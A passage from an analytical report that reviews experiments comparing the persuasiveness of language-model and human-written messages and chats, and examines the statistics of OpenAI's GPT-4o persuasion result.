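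The arithmetic also differs, because OpenAI's definition draws the two replies at random, apparently without requiring them to answer the same post. If the human replies to ten posts have ratings of 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and so on up to 3.8, and a model's reply to each post scores 0.1 higher, the model's win rate is 100%. But its percentile is only 55, because a random model reply beats a random human reply 55% of the time. In the other pairings, the human reply is to a different post and is rated higher than the model's.

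OpenAI also reports "win-rates" from a test in which people see two models' social media messages side by side and pick the more persuasive one. The test has no human baseline, and the results are close. OpenAI reported a win rate for o1 against GPT-4o of 47.1% in one system card and 53.3% in the next.

### What a report should state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, covers some of the information that readers need about a human baseline: the number of people, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, and what resources they could use. A report on persuasive writing should also supply the details missing from OpenAI's GPT-4o card, including the number of readers, the exact stances, the opinion questions, the human writers and the instructions to the model. Beyond those, it should state:

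- **The human texts:** when and for what purpose the writers produced them, and what the writers earned.
- **The model's texts:** the exact version of the model, and how many different prompts the researchers used.
- **Selection:** how many drafts each side produced, who or what chose among them, and whether new readers took part in the final comparison.
- **Length and accuracy:** the word counts on both sides, and any factual errors that the researchers found or corrected.
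- **The readers' knowledge:** what the label, consent form and instructions told them about the author and its aim.
- **The topics:** who chose them, and how strongly people already felt about them.
- **The outcome:** whether the researchers measured people's opinions or their ratings of the text.

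## What have studies of model-written and human-written texts found?

Most experiments on single written messages have found language models about as persuasive as human writers. In 2021 GPT-3 was slightly less persuasive than covert foreign propaganda, and GPT-4 was later more persuasive than political consultants on some positions but not on others. Newer models have since replaced these, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They are still useful because the researchers published far more about their texts, readers and numbers than OpenAI did for GPT-4o.

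### The first comparisons

In the propaganda experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, GPT-3's articles had 83% of the persuasive effect of the original propaganda articles. The researchers gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing each original's main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects to show it the style. It wrote 18 articles, three on each of six topics. Each of the 8,221 American participants read articles on two topics.

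GPT-3's shortfall of 3.9 percentage points came mostly from a few bad articles. On most topics, each of its three articles was about as persuasive as the original. But one of its articles claiming that the United States attacked Syria to control an oil-rich region was significantly less persuasive than the original. So were two of its three articles claiming that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall.

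The originals were not a high standard, since they contained typos and grammatical errors and only 38.7% of their readers found them trustworthy. The procedure may also have helped GPT-3, because the researchers decided what each original's main point was, gave GPT-3 that point, and asked readers whether they agreed with it, although some originals made several points.

In a review in the newsletter *Reasonable People*, Stafford (2024) doubts that the readers were really persuaded. Someone with no firm view who has just read that most US drone strikes target civilians might reasonably agree when asked, without believing it strongly or for long. This is a good reason to distrust the size of the effects (around 20 points), but it matters less for the gap between GPT-3 and the propagandists, because it applies to both sets of readers.

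Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, compared model-written messages with ones by ordinary people. In experiments run in late 2022, they used GPT-3 to write messages supporting a ban on smoking in public places and GPT-3.5 for ones supporting a ban on assault weapons. For each policy they collected 50 messages from the model and 50 from people recruited online, so one unusually good or bad message could not decide the result. They offered $100 to whoever wrote the most persuasive message.

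Participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after reading. The table gives the effects in points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Smoking ban (1,203 people) | Assault weapons ban (2,016 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Model messages minus control | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) |
| Human messages minus control | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) |
| Model minus human | 0.26 (−1.60 to 2.12) | −0.52 (−1.74 to 0.70) |

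The model won one case and lost the other, and chance could easily explain both differences. Its messages were also longer than the human-written ones, at 189 words against 158 on smoking and 285 against 242 on guns. If length helps, the model would have done slightly worse under a strict word limit.

The model's messages and the human messages had similar effects but were written differently. Readers thought the model's messages came from better informed, more logical and less angry writers, and the human messages from writers more inclined to tell stories. Most readers didn't realise that a machine was involved. In the assault weapons experiment, 94.4% of those who read a model's message thought a person had written it.

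### Do people improve the result by choosing among the model's texts?

GPT-3's worst articles were easy to spot. When someone read all 18 and removed the two that never made the intended claim, average agreement with the claims rose from 43.5% to 45.6%. The 1.8-point gap between GPT-3's articles and the human-written originals was then no longer statistically significant.

Two of the 18 articles could lower the average that much only if they scored about 19 points below the other GPT-3 articles on the same topics. A typical GPT-3 article has an effect of roughly 19 points, so these two probably persuaded hardly anyone.

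Goldstein and colleagues also tried improving the instructions by correcting the example articles and replacing the excerpt from the original with their own plain statement of its main point. Agreement rose to 46.4%, again not significantly different from the 47.4% for the originals. Because readers were then asked about that same statement, some of the gain may have come from GPT-3's articles matching the survey question more closely.

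The highest figure in the paper is 52.7%, which is above the figure for the original articles. The researchers got it by keeping, for each topic, only the article from the improved instructions that had produced the most agreement. Stafford objects that this result is meaningless because throwing away the low scores has to raise the average.

That objection is valid for the comparison with humans, because there was only one original per topic and the propagandists had no chance to drop their weaker work. But luck probably doesn't explain all of the rise from 46.4% to 52.7%. The experiment had 42 articles (6 originals and 18 from GPT-3 under each of two sets of instructions). If readers divided evenly among them, each article had about 390 readers and a standard error of about 2.5 points. The best of three equally persuasive articles would score about 2 points above their average by chance.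 The rise was 6.3 points, so some articles probably were more persuasive than others, and a propagandist who could test drafts on readers would benefit.

Choosing messages without test results seems to help less. Bai and colleagues asked 300 people per policy to read five of the model's messages and pick the one most likely to persuade. The chosen messages beat the model's unselected messages by 1.45 points on smoking and 0.52 on guns. The combined difference was 0.94 points, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88. Selection may have helped a little, but the chosen messages were not significantly more persuasive than the human ones on either policy.

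These results may differ because people can recognise a failed article but are poor at ranking competent ones. If so, this kind of human checking should become less useful as models stop producing failed articles.

People may not change much of a model's text in everyday use. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to edit a model's paragraph until it reflected their own opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor.

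### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Anthropic's 2024 test covered many more topics, 28 in all. People were unlikely to have firm opinions on them; they included content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. Each topic had one claim for and one against, making 56 claims. Three people wrote an argument for each claim, and each of five Claude models wrote four, each from a different prompt. Anthropic recruited 3,832 people in total.

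The human arguments had the highest average score. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, scored slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Anthropic concluded that the model was "roughly as persuasive as humans". The human writers were not experts in persuasion, which Anthropic lists as a limitation.

The conclusion may be true, but a non-significant difference is weak evidence for it, since a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

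Suppose the true effect of the professional's sugar-tax article is 6 points and that of the model's is 4. Researchers would still find no significant difference about 82% of the time with 500 readers per article, and about 94% of the time with 50. Such a result therefore doesn't prove that the articles are equally persuasive, since it is more likely when researchers recruit fewer readers, even though the true difference is the same.

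Anthropic's comparison of five models and human writers has 15 possible pairs, and testing them all at the 5% level would probably produce some false alarms. Anthropic therefore corrected for multiple comparisons by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results that count as significant. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid claiming differences that don't exist, but it also makes real differences harder to detect.

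Averaging over the four prompts may also have lowered Claude 3 Opus's score, since the most persuasive prompt overall was one that let the model invent facts and sources.

Anthropic's test also could not reliably show whether the human or model arguments were more persuasive on a particular claim. Three people rated each argument, so each claim had nine ratings for its human arguments and twelve for those of any one model. The test is much better suited to estimating an average over many topics.

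To support a claim of equality, researchers need to show that any remaining difference is too small to matter. One method is a *non-inferiority test*, which checks whether the model falls short of the human baseline by less than a margin fixed in advance. Based on the intervals from Bai and colleagues, the model could plausibly have been as much as 1.60 points behind on smoking and 1.74 on guns. It would pass on both policies with a margin of 2 points but fail on both with a margin of 1 point.

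A margin of two points on a 100-point scale is loose when the human messages about guns moved people by only 2.35 points. If that figure is right, a model 1.74 points behind would have only about a quarter of the human effect. With effects this small, an interval can look narrow on the 100-point scale but be wide relative to the effect.

Bai and colleagues offer some direct evidence for equality. They report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about 25 to 1 on smoking and 23 to 1 on guns. But the ratio depends on how large a difference the second hypothesis predicts. If it predicts large gaps, a small observed gap is strong evidence against it, even though a true gap of 1 point would still fit the data.

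### How much depends on the individual text?

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. It is the journal version of the study used earlier as an example of the standard design. The experiment had 25,982 readers and used 720 messages from 24 models, three from each model on each of ten policy stances. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

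The comparison used only ten human messages, one per stance. The selection favours the humans, because an earlier study had already found their messages persuasive, while the models' messages were the first ones the researchers generated.

A model of average size for the study moved readers by 5.77 points (interval 4.07 to 7.48). The researchers also estimated how much the true effects varied, after allowing for chance:

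| Source of variation | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| Between individual messages | 3.42 |
| Between policy issues | 2.32 |
| Between models, after allowing for their size | 0.98 |

Persuasiveness varied more from message to message than between two models of similar size. If human messages vary as much as model messages, with a standard deviation of 3.42 points, the choice of messages alone gives an average over ten human messages a standard error of 3.42/√10, or about 1.1 points.

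The human messages also had few readers, only 5% of participants or about 130 per stance, compared with about 240 per stance for Claude 3 Opus. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the difference on a single stance would be about 3.3 points. Claude would have needed a lead of about 6.4 points for a statistically significant win on that stance, which is more than the whole effect of a typical message. The design suited the researchers' main question, about model size, but would be a poor basis for counting wins.

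On that main question, they found that larger models were more persuasive, but that the gains shrank quickly as models grew. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) were about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which were probably many times larger. The best-fitting curve predicted that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion.

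Much of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing messages that were legible, stayed on topic and argued the correct side. The researchers gave each message one point for each of these criteria. They estimated that models averaging 2 or less out of 3 had no persuasive effect. After they adjusted for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness.

This fits the two failed GPT-3 articles in the propaganda experiment. It also helps explain why the early gap between models and people closed so quickly, since the best models had a perfect score by 2024. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not assign the scores at random, so something else about the better models could be responsible.

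The prediction about future models concerns only the effect of size in models that nobody has specifically trained to persuade. It doesn't rule out gains from better training.

### GPT-4 against political consultants

The human writers in these experiments were propagandists, researchers and members of the public. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead used messages from professional political consultants. It tested messages on both sides of three divisive issues, six cases in all, on 4,955 Americans. GPT-4 wrote some messages without a persona and others in the voice of a Democrat or a Republican.

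The table shows GPT-4's lead over the consultants in points. A minus sign means the consultants were ahead. In the last column, GPT-4 wrote in the voice of the reader's own party.

| What the message argued | GPT-4 writing normally | GPT-4 as a fellow partisan |
|---|---|---|
| US elections are rigged | 4.14 (p = 0.002) | 6.69 (p < 0.001) |
| Deportations are a good solution | 3.39 (p = 0.02) | 4.88 (p < 0.001) |
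| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | 6.27 (p < 0.001) | 5.94 (p < 0.001) |
| US elections are not rigged | 0.86 (p = 0.41) | −1.58 (p = 0.12) |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −0.07 (p = 0.95) | −1.13 (p = 0.18) |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.49 (p = 0.35) | 1.15 (p = 0.49) |

GPT-4, writing normally, won five of the six cases, and three of those wins were statistically significant. The deportations result is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. GPT-4's lead averaged about 2.7 points across all six cases.

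That average combines GPT-4's average lead of 4.6 points on the three positions associated with the American right with its lead of only 0.8 points on the three associated with the left. An experiment that tested only one of these groups would have found either a large advantage for the model or little difference, depending on the group.

GPT-4 may have been especially good at writing for the right, or the consultants especially bad at it. Either way, Hackenburg and colleagues say that the model rivalled the experts and exceeded them on some issues, which is more accurate than the broader claim that GPT-4 beats political consultants. They had planned only the comparison with the role-playing version before seeing the data, so the results in the middle column deserve a little less confidence.

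GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive on average when it wrote in the voice of the reader's own party than when it wrote normally. Readers correctly identified the party it was imitating only 46% of the time.

This is the published experiment most similar to OpenAI's text test, since both used professional writers and divisive political topics. GPT-4 outperformed the consultants overall, whereas the newer GPT-4o did not beat OpenAI's professionals in aggregate. A decline in the models' persuasiveness is very unlikely to be the reason. The two tests used different writers and issues, and OpenAI's included chats as well as articles, and any of these differences would be a simpler explanation.

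### What happens when the studies are combined?

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate. In *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched for direct comparisons of models and humans up to May 2025. They found seven usable studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate results.

Because the studies used different scales, the researchers divided each difference between model and human by the standard deviation of people's answers. The average was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, that is a lead of 0.6 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 2.8.

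The 12 results differed by much more than chance would produce, and the researchers estimate that 76% of the variation reflected real differences between the experiments. If the results were about equally precise, the true difference between model and human would have a standard deviation of about 0.11 across experiments, or about 3 points on the same scale. Models could therefore be clearly ahead in some settings and clearly behind in others, even though the average difference is near zero.

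Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the models' persuasiveness relative to humans depended on the type of model, the subject, or the choice between a single message and a conversation. None of these factors made a significant difference on its own. When they analysed all three together, several effects became significant, and conversations appeared to favour the models strongly. But the combined analysis estimates six parameters from only 12 results, and it implies that the GPT-3 generation was more persuasive than the GPT-4 generation, which is hard to believe. The researchers warn that it may be fitting noise.

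Only seven of the 12 results in the meta-analysis concern single messages, and all seven come from tests of GPT-4 or older models. Two of the seven are based on people's ratings of the messages instead of changes in their opinions. Three others come from the experiments by Goldstein and colleagues and Bai and colleagues, so the meta-analysis does not independently confirm those studies. It does not include Anthropic's test or the experiments with consultants and with 24 models.

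### Is there newer evidence?

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared a current model's articles with professional op-eds or campaign copy and measured the change in readers' opinions. The large 2026 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues and in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested models in conversation. Several smaller or less direct tests of written messages favour the models.

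*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared charity appeals by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, with appeals by humans. The human writers in one experiment had an academic background in behavioural science, and those in another were members of the public with a financial incentive to raise the most money. Participants read six social media posts, rated their persuasiveness and could donate part of a 10-cent bonus to the charities. The model's appeals did better overall. Donating money is a more concrete outcome than stating an opinion, but ten cents is very little to give up. Asking for a donation is also a different task from changing someone's mind about an issue such as immigration.

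Hayes and Meader (2026) report in a conference poster, *Leading and Misleading*, that AI authors beat human authors on every measure they used. The advantage was smaller for changing attitudes and behaviour, the outcomes that matter most here. Their abstract gives no figures and doesn't name the model, so it adds little evidence.

The study of writing assistance by Röttger and colleagues is larger and covers 100 British political propositions. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the AI-assisted ones 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, on a 100-point scale, than paragraphs the same writers had written alone. These qualities might make a text more persuasive, but the writers were ordinary people explaining their opinions rather than professionals trying to persuade, so we can't infer from these gaps how a model would do against a good columnist.

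The table lists the main political experiments on single messages. Participant numbers include control groups and the readers of every model's messages if a study tested several models.

| Study | Model | Human baseline | Topics | Participants | Model minus human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | GPT-3 | Covert foreign propaganda | 6 | 8,221 | −3.9 points in the share who agreed |
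| Bai and colleagues | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Members of the public | 2 | 3,219 | +0.3 and −0.5 points, neither significant |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | Non-expert writers | 28 (56 claims) | 3,832 | Humans slightly ahead, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (model size) | 24 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus | Researchers' messages, already found persuasive | 10 | 25,982 | No model significantly ahead |
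| Hackenburg and colleagues (consultants) | GPT-4 | Political consultants | 3 (6 positions) | 4,955 | +2.7 points on average, mostly from right-leaning positions |

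## Do newer models beat professional persuaders?

Newer models beat professional persuaders in live text chats. Since 2025, researchers have found them more persuasive than champion debaters, paid fundraisers and campaign advertisements, usually by several points. These results are much better evidence about chatbots than about written articles.

### Chats with debaters and fundraisers

The best evidence comes from the four preregistered 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which included 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a model, and rated the stance again. The typical chat lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a version of GPT-4o.

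The human persuaders included a random sample of online workers. To find better persuaders, the researchers also ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth as "selected laypeople". The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

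| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | The models' lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The models moved opinions by about 12.9 points, nearly twice as much as the canvassers and about one and a half times as much as the debaters. Among participants who had opposed the stance, 48% supported it after chatting with a model, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

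The models' 4.6-point lead over the debaters may be too low, because it uses the models' average effect across three experiments. In the debaters' own experiment, the models led by 6.0 points (interval 4.6 to 7.4). This comparison is fairer because both sides were persuading people from the same pool at the same time.

The canvassers did no better than the selected laypeople, even though the researchers paid them £140 an hour and gave them the issues a week in advance. They are probably more experienced at talking to people than typing to them, which is a different skill. The debaters are therefore a harder test for the models.

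Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that other people, such as experienced salespeople or politicians, might do better than anyone they tested. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, who might have listened more to a friend or their doctor. The participants had all volunteered for online surveys, so they may have been unusually willing to discuss politics with a stranger for 15 minutes.

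The software also put the humans at a disadvantage. To keep AI-written text out of the human chats, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A debater who had spent hours researching an issue therefore had to type every argument from scratch while the participant waited.

### Why were the models ahead?

The models' lead seems to come mainly from how much they can write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply, while the models took less than a second and wrote over five times as many words. Multiplying the average reply length by the average number of turns gives about 1,900 words per chat for an unrestricted model and 280 for a debater after coaching. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the two sides tied.

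With room for more words, the unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per chat, compared with about 12 for the restricted models. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, human persuaders were only 0.9 points less persuasive than the unrestricted models, with an interval from 3.0 points less to 1.1 points more.

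This is strong evidence that volume matters, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade readers, because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims, and the restriction changed the models' speed, output length and claims together. A long list of facts might also work simply by making the case look strong.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade. The number of *accurate* claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasiveness, less than the total number of claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

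### Donations and lasting effects

In the fourth experiment, the persuaders tried to raise money rather than change opinions. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and compared them with Claude Opus 4.6. After the chat, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Claude's lead was 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The researchers describe Claude as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is much less certain than the lead, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The stake was also only a pound, and someone who gives away part of a survey bonus might not agree to a monthly donation.

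In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the participants again. For the political chats, 2,782 people answered, five to ten months after their conversations:

| | Effect straight after the chat (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| Models minus humans | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) |

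The models were still ahead, but their effect had shrunk by about 85% and their lead by nearly three quarters. For donations, neither side had a detectable effect after about four and a half months. The follow-up was not preregistered, so a lead as small as 1.5 points should be treated with some caution.

Part of the effect lasts long enough to matter in an election campaign. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained after one month. That study was much larger, with 76,977 participants and 19 models, but it had no human persuaders.

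### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

A campaign deciding whether to use a chatbot might care less about whether it beats debaters than whether it beats the advertisements the campaign already buys. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Chen, Kalla and Le, compares chatbots with campaign advertisements, covering seven models and 19,145 participants. Its two issues, a $15 federal minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, both fall under topics in OpenAI's GPT-4o test.

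In their first experiment, in August 2025, people assigned to the immigration issue watched an unrelated video, watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate arguing for the policy, or chatted with a model that argued for it. The advocate's video raised the share of people supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points. The models raised it by 20.3 points on average, 6.8 points more than the video, a difference that would very rarely occur by chance.

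The minimum wage result is less reliable. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so the researchers used a result from their earlier study, in which an advertisement moved opinion by 9.7 points. They then reweighted that study's participants to resemble the new ones, which lowered the figure to 5.9. The models moved opinion by 13.6 points on average, so their lead is 7.7 points with the reweighting and 3.9 without it (with an interval of roughly 0.5 to 7.3). Oddly, the reweighting also halved the standard error, although reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise.

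The table gives the effects in percentage points for each model in the first experiment:

| | For in-state tuition | Against a $15 minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Human advertisement | 13.5 | 5.9 (reweighted) |

Every model beat the advertisement on both issues. But a person speaking at a normal pace says about 150 words a minute, while the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words and could answer objections. The experiment shows that a campaign might gain more from a chat than from a short video, if it can persuade people to have the chat, but not that a model would write a better script for the video.

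Chen and colleagues tested newer models in November 2025, but this time did not compare them with humans. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing opinion. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by 16.7 points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7, each with a standard error of 1.4. Claude was clearly ahead of Grok, but chance could explain its lead over GPT-5.

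The ranking also depended on the instructions. Across both issues, GPT-5 had an effect of 20.4 points when the researchers simply told it to persuade, and 11.0 when they told it to rely on information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had effects of 17.4 and 20.3 points under the same two instructions. GPT-5 was therefore ahead of Claude with the first instruction and far behind with the second, so an experiment that used only one of them could have ranked either model higher.

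These results cast doubt on the idea that facts explain the models' success. Chen and colleagues had another model rate the style of 4,790 chats. Larger changes of opinion went with more calls to action, such as asking someone to sign a petition, but not with heavier use of sources and numbers. This evidence is also only a correlation, and a chatbot may bring up a petition because the other person already seems convinced. But it suggests that adding facts to a model's text won't always make it more persuasive.

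### When the lead shrinks

The models' advantage also depends on what they are arguing for and how often people hear from them. Liu, Salvi and colleagues studied this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). They gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and paid them for answering correctly. Some people worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. The human persuaders were online workers, not professionals, but they earned more when they succeeded.

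| | Correct answers | Change from working alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| A human argued for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| A human argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 |

Claude was more persuasive than the humans when arguing for both correct and wrong answers, but its advantage was larger for wrong answers. The researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3 and compared it with the humans from the first experiment. People followed DeepSeek's advice 62.6% of the time and the humans' advice 59.3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.073). DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than the humans only when it argued for wrong answers.

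Both models also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders stayed about the same. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human. This lead shrank by about one point per question, to about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek's lead started at about 7 points and had disappeared by the end.

The decline occurred mostly when the models argued for wrong answers, probably because people noticed the answers were wrong. After people confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The human persuaders did not lose trust in this way.

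A political chatbot might not lose its advantage so quickly. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and quiz questions have answers that people may already know. Someone reading about the minimum wage has far fewer chances to notice that the writer is wrong. The result is still a reason not to assume that a lead from one conversation would persist over ten.

An older model did about as well as experienced debaters in a formal contest. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, in 100 debates against 20 human debaters. It had a win rate of 51.2% and ranked sixth out of 21. With 100 debates, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 61%. Five raters decided the wins by judging who argued better, so the win rate doesn't measure how far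 each side moved opinions.

### What do chats tell us about articles?

To compare the two formats, researchers need the same model to produce both. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message by a model and others chat with that model. GPT-4o's messages moved opinions by 6.1 points, and its chats by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the messages had an effect of 6.9 points and the chats added another 3.6. The chats were therefore about half as persuasive again as the messages. (The paper gives 41% for GPT-4o, but 2.9 is 48% of 6.1.)

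The gap may be due partly to length as well as to the ability to answer back. The chats in this study lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, so participants probably saw more arguments. A full-length op-ed might close some of the gap.

The difference matters for interpreting OpenAI's result, which combined GPT-4o's articles and chats, because including chats can make a model look like a better writer than it is. Suppose half of the twelve comparisons involved chats, a chat was worth 3 points more than an article, and the aggregate difference from the professionals was zero. GPT-4o's chats would then have been 1.5 points ahead of the professionals' articles, and its articles 1.5 points behind.

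The 2026 results don't show how a current model's written message would compare with an elite debater's article, because both the models' and the debaters' figures come from chats. If the models' 12.9 points are also one and a half times what a written message would achieve, the message would have an effect of about 8.6 points, close to the debaters' 8.3. But the debaters' articles might be less persuasive than their chats without the back-and-forth, or more persuasive because they could research and revise each sentence.

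Models lose most of their speed advantage when the format is an article. How long the text took to write makes no difference to readers, and a columnist can look up as many facts as the word limit allows. The closest test of this is the tie between the restricted models and the coached debaters. The models still wrote slightly more, about 350 words per chat against 280, because their conversations had more turns.

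We might also expect newer models to write better articles than GPT-4o did in 2024, because developers keep training models after their basic training on text, and this can change their persuasiveness a lot. In the 2025 study, a version of GPT-4o dated two days before OpenAI's system card had an effect of 8.6 points in chats, compared with 11.8 for a version from March 2025. OpenAI's test may therefore have been out of date for GPT-4o itself within eight months. We don't know how much of that gain would carry over to articles. GPT-4.5's messages were only 0.8 points more persuasive than GPT-4o's, and the figures for the two models come from separate experiments.

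Fact-checking a model's article and replacing its false statistics with true ones might preserve most of its persuasive effect. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o, from March 2025, also made more false claims. However, when the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

The best guess is that a current model's article would be about as persuasive as a professional's of the same length. The 2026 chat results are not a good reason to expect the model to lead by 5 points. The model might still be more persuasive if it could write a longer article, or if its user tested dozens of drafts on readers and published the best.

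## What does a score of three wins in twelve show?

The answer depends on what OpenAI meant by "exceeded". If any lead over the human text counted, three wins in twelve suggest that GPT-4o was slightly behind, although a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven if the two were equally persuasive. If only statistically significant leads counted, three wins are strong evidence that the model was really ahead in at least one case.

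### If any lead counts as a win

Suppose the model and the professionals are equally persuasive in every case. The model then wins each comparison with probability ½, like a coin landing heads. Twelve coins can land in 2¹² = 4,096 ways. One of these has no heads, 12 have one, 66 have two and 220 have three, which makes 299 ways of getting three heads or fewer. The chance of three or fewer wins is therefore 299/4,096, or 7.3%.

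Nine or more wins would be just as unlikely. A test for a difference in either direction counts both possibilities, which doubles the probability to 14.6%. This is called the *sign test* because it uses only the sign of each difference. Since 14.6% is above the usual 5% cut-off, the score isn't significant evidence that the model was less persuasive.

The result was one case away from significance. *Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence* (Nikolakopoulos, 2020) points out that with twelve cases, the sign test rejects equality only if there are fewer than three wins or more than nine. Two wins would have given p = 0.039. openMetaAnalysis' *Vote Counting with the Binomial Test and Wilson Confidence Interval Calculator* quotes a medical example with the same p-value, in which 10 of 12 studies favoured midwife-led care, and its suggested summary begins "There was evidence".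 So if one narrow win for GPT-4o had gone to the humans, a reader could have called the model significantly less persuasive.

The sign test also misses real deficits when there are so few cases. A model with a true 25% chance of winning each case would score two wins or fewer only 39% of the time.

The win rate of 25% is just as uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval for three wins in twelve runs from 5.5% to 57.2%, and the approximate Wilson interval runs from 8.9% to 53.2%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, generally prefer the Wilson interval for small AI tests because the exact one tends to be wider than necessary. Both intervals include 50%, so neither rules out that the model's articles and the human-written ones are equally persuasive.

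The most familiar formula gives a different answer, but it is unreliable for small tests. Its 95% interval, 0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/12), runs from 0.5% to 49.5% and seems to show that the model loses more often than it wins. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian calculation that treats every win rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely at first, then updates on the result. For three wins in twelve, it gives a 95% probability that the true win rate is below 50%. This seems like stronger evidence against the model than a p-value of 14.6%, but it depends partly on the starting assumption. In most earlier experiments, models and human writers were close to equal, and starting with more weight on win rates near 50% would give a lower probability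 that the true rate is below 50%.

### If only a significant lead counts

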